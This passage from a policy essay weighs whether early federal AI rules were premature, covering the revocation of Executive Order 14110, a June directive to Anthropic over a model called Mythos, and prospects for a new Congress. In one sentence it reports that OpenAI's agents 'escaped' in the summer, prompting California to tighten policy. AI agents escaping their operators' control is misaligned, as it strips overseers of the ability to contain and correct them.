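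The most plausible account combines several of these causes. The election brought in officials who disliked the federal measures, partly because of industry and China, and they could reverse the measures at once because no law required them. Without a prior disaster, doing so carried less political risk. Mythos then made regulatory restraint look riskier. The explanation that the federal measures were reversed because they were premature has the least support, although they may still have been premature.

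### Cheap to reverse, but not because of evidence

A president could easily cancel Executive Order 14110, and Collingridge would have approved of that. But a corrigible decision also requires somebody to find out whether it was a mistake, and nobody established whether this order was. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, which suggests that Trump would have revoked it whatever companies reported under it.

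In the earlier invented example, a repealable rule had an expected cost of 10, against 30 for waiting, because the government would repeal it only after learning that the risk was not real. Suppose instead that, with probability *q*, a new government repeals the rule early, whatever the evidence, and the rule then prevents none of the harm. The expected cost rises to 10 + 30*q*. If *q* is one half, the cost is 25, and the advantage over waiting falls from 20 to 5. An early rule therefore needs some protection from a change of government, as well as a way to end when the evidence is against it.

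The revocation probably deprived the government of some information, although voluntary testing continued. Federal officials would probably have learned about Mythos sooner if developers had still been required to report large training runs and test results.

California has come closer to learning from experience. Newsom returned to stricter ideas only after OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer, and he would have had much less reason to do so if they had caused no trouble. This kind of learning is roughly what Collingridge hoped for, although it took two years.

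### Ball's prediction after June

Ball was right that the federal government would not stay indifferent. He had also argued in *The Timing of AI Regulation* that it would not need new powers, because it already had various tools to control how AI spreads. Anthropic's same-day compliance with the June directive supports this in practice, but the tool officials chose was a poor legal fit.

Ball also claimed that there would be time to update public policy. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, eight months after Mythos. He had 6 to 18 months in mind, so it is too soon to say he was wrong.

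It is also unclear whether the government acted in time to prevent anything. If Anthropic's account is correct, the directive responded to a false alarm, which shows that officials were willing to act but not that they could recognise a real danger. A similar letter would have done very little against an open-weight model.

The events of June better support the fear that the government would improvise controls without clear law. Even Anthropic did not object to the power itself, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

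An earlier law might not have guaranteed such a process. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the Trump administration generally prefers to govern through broad executive discretion and bypass ordinary procedures. Such an administration could have applied a licensing law selectively or gone around it. Still, safeguards like those in drug regulation would have given a company a much better case in court.

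### The new Congress

The November elections may change this. WilmerHale reports that Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, and expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January 2027. It predicts hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models and how the administration has used its powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who worked on the bipartisan draft, told Fortune she wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

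Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects many members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that the president can veto it. To override a veto, the Democrats would need about 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. Londono hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light law both sides can accept.
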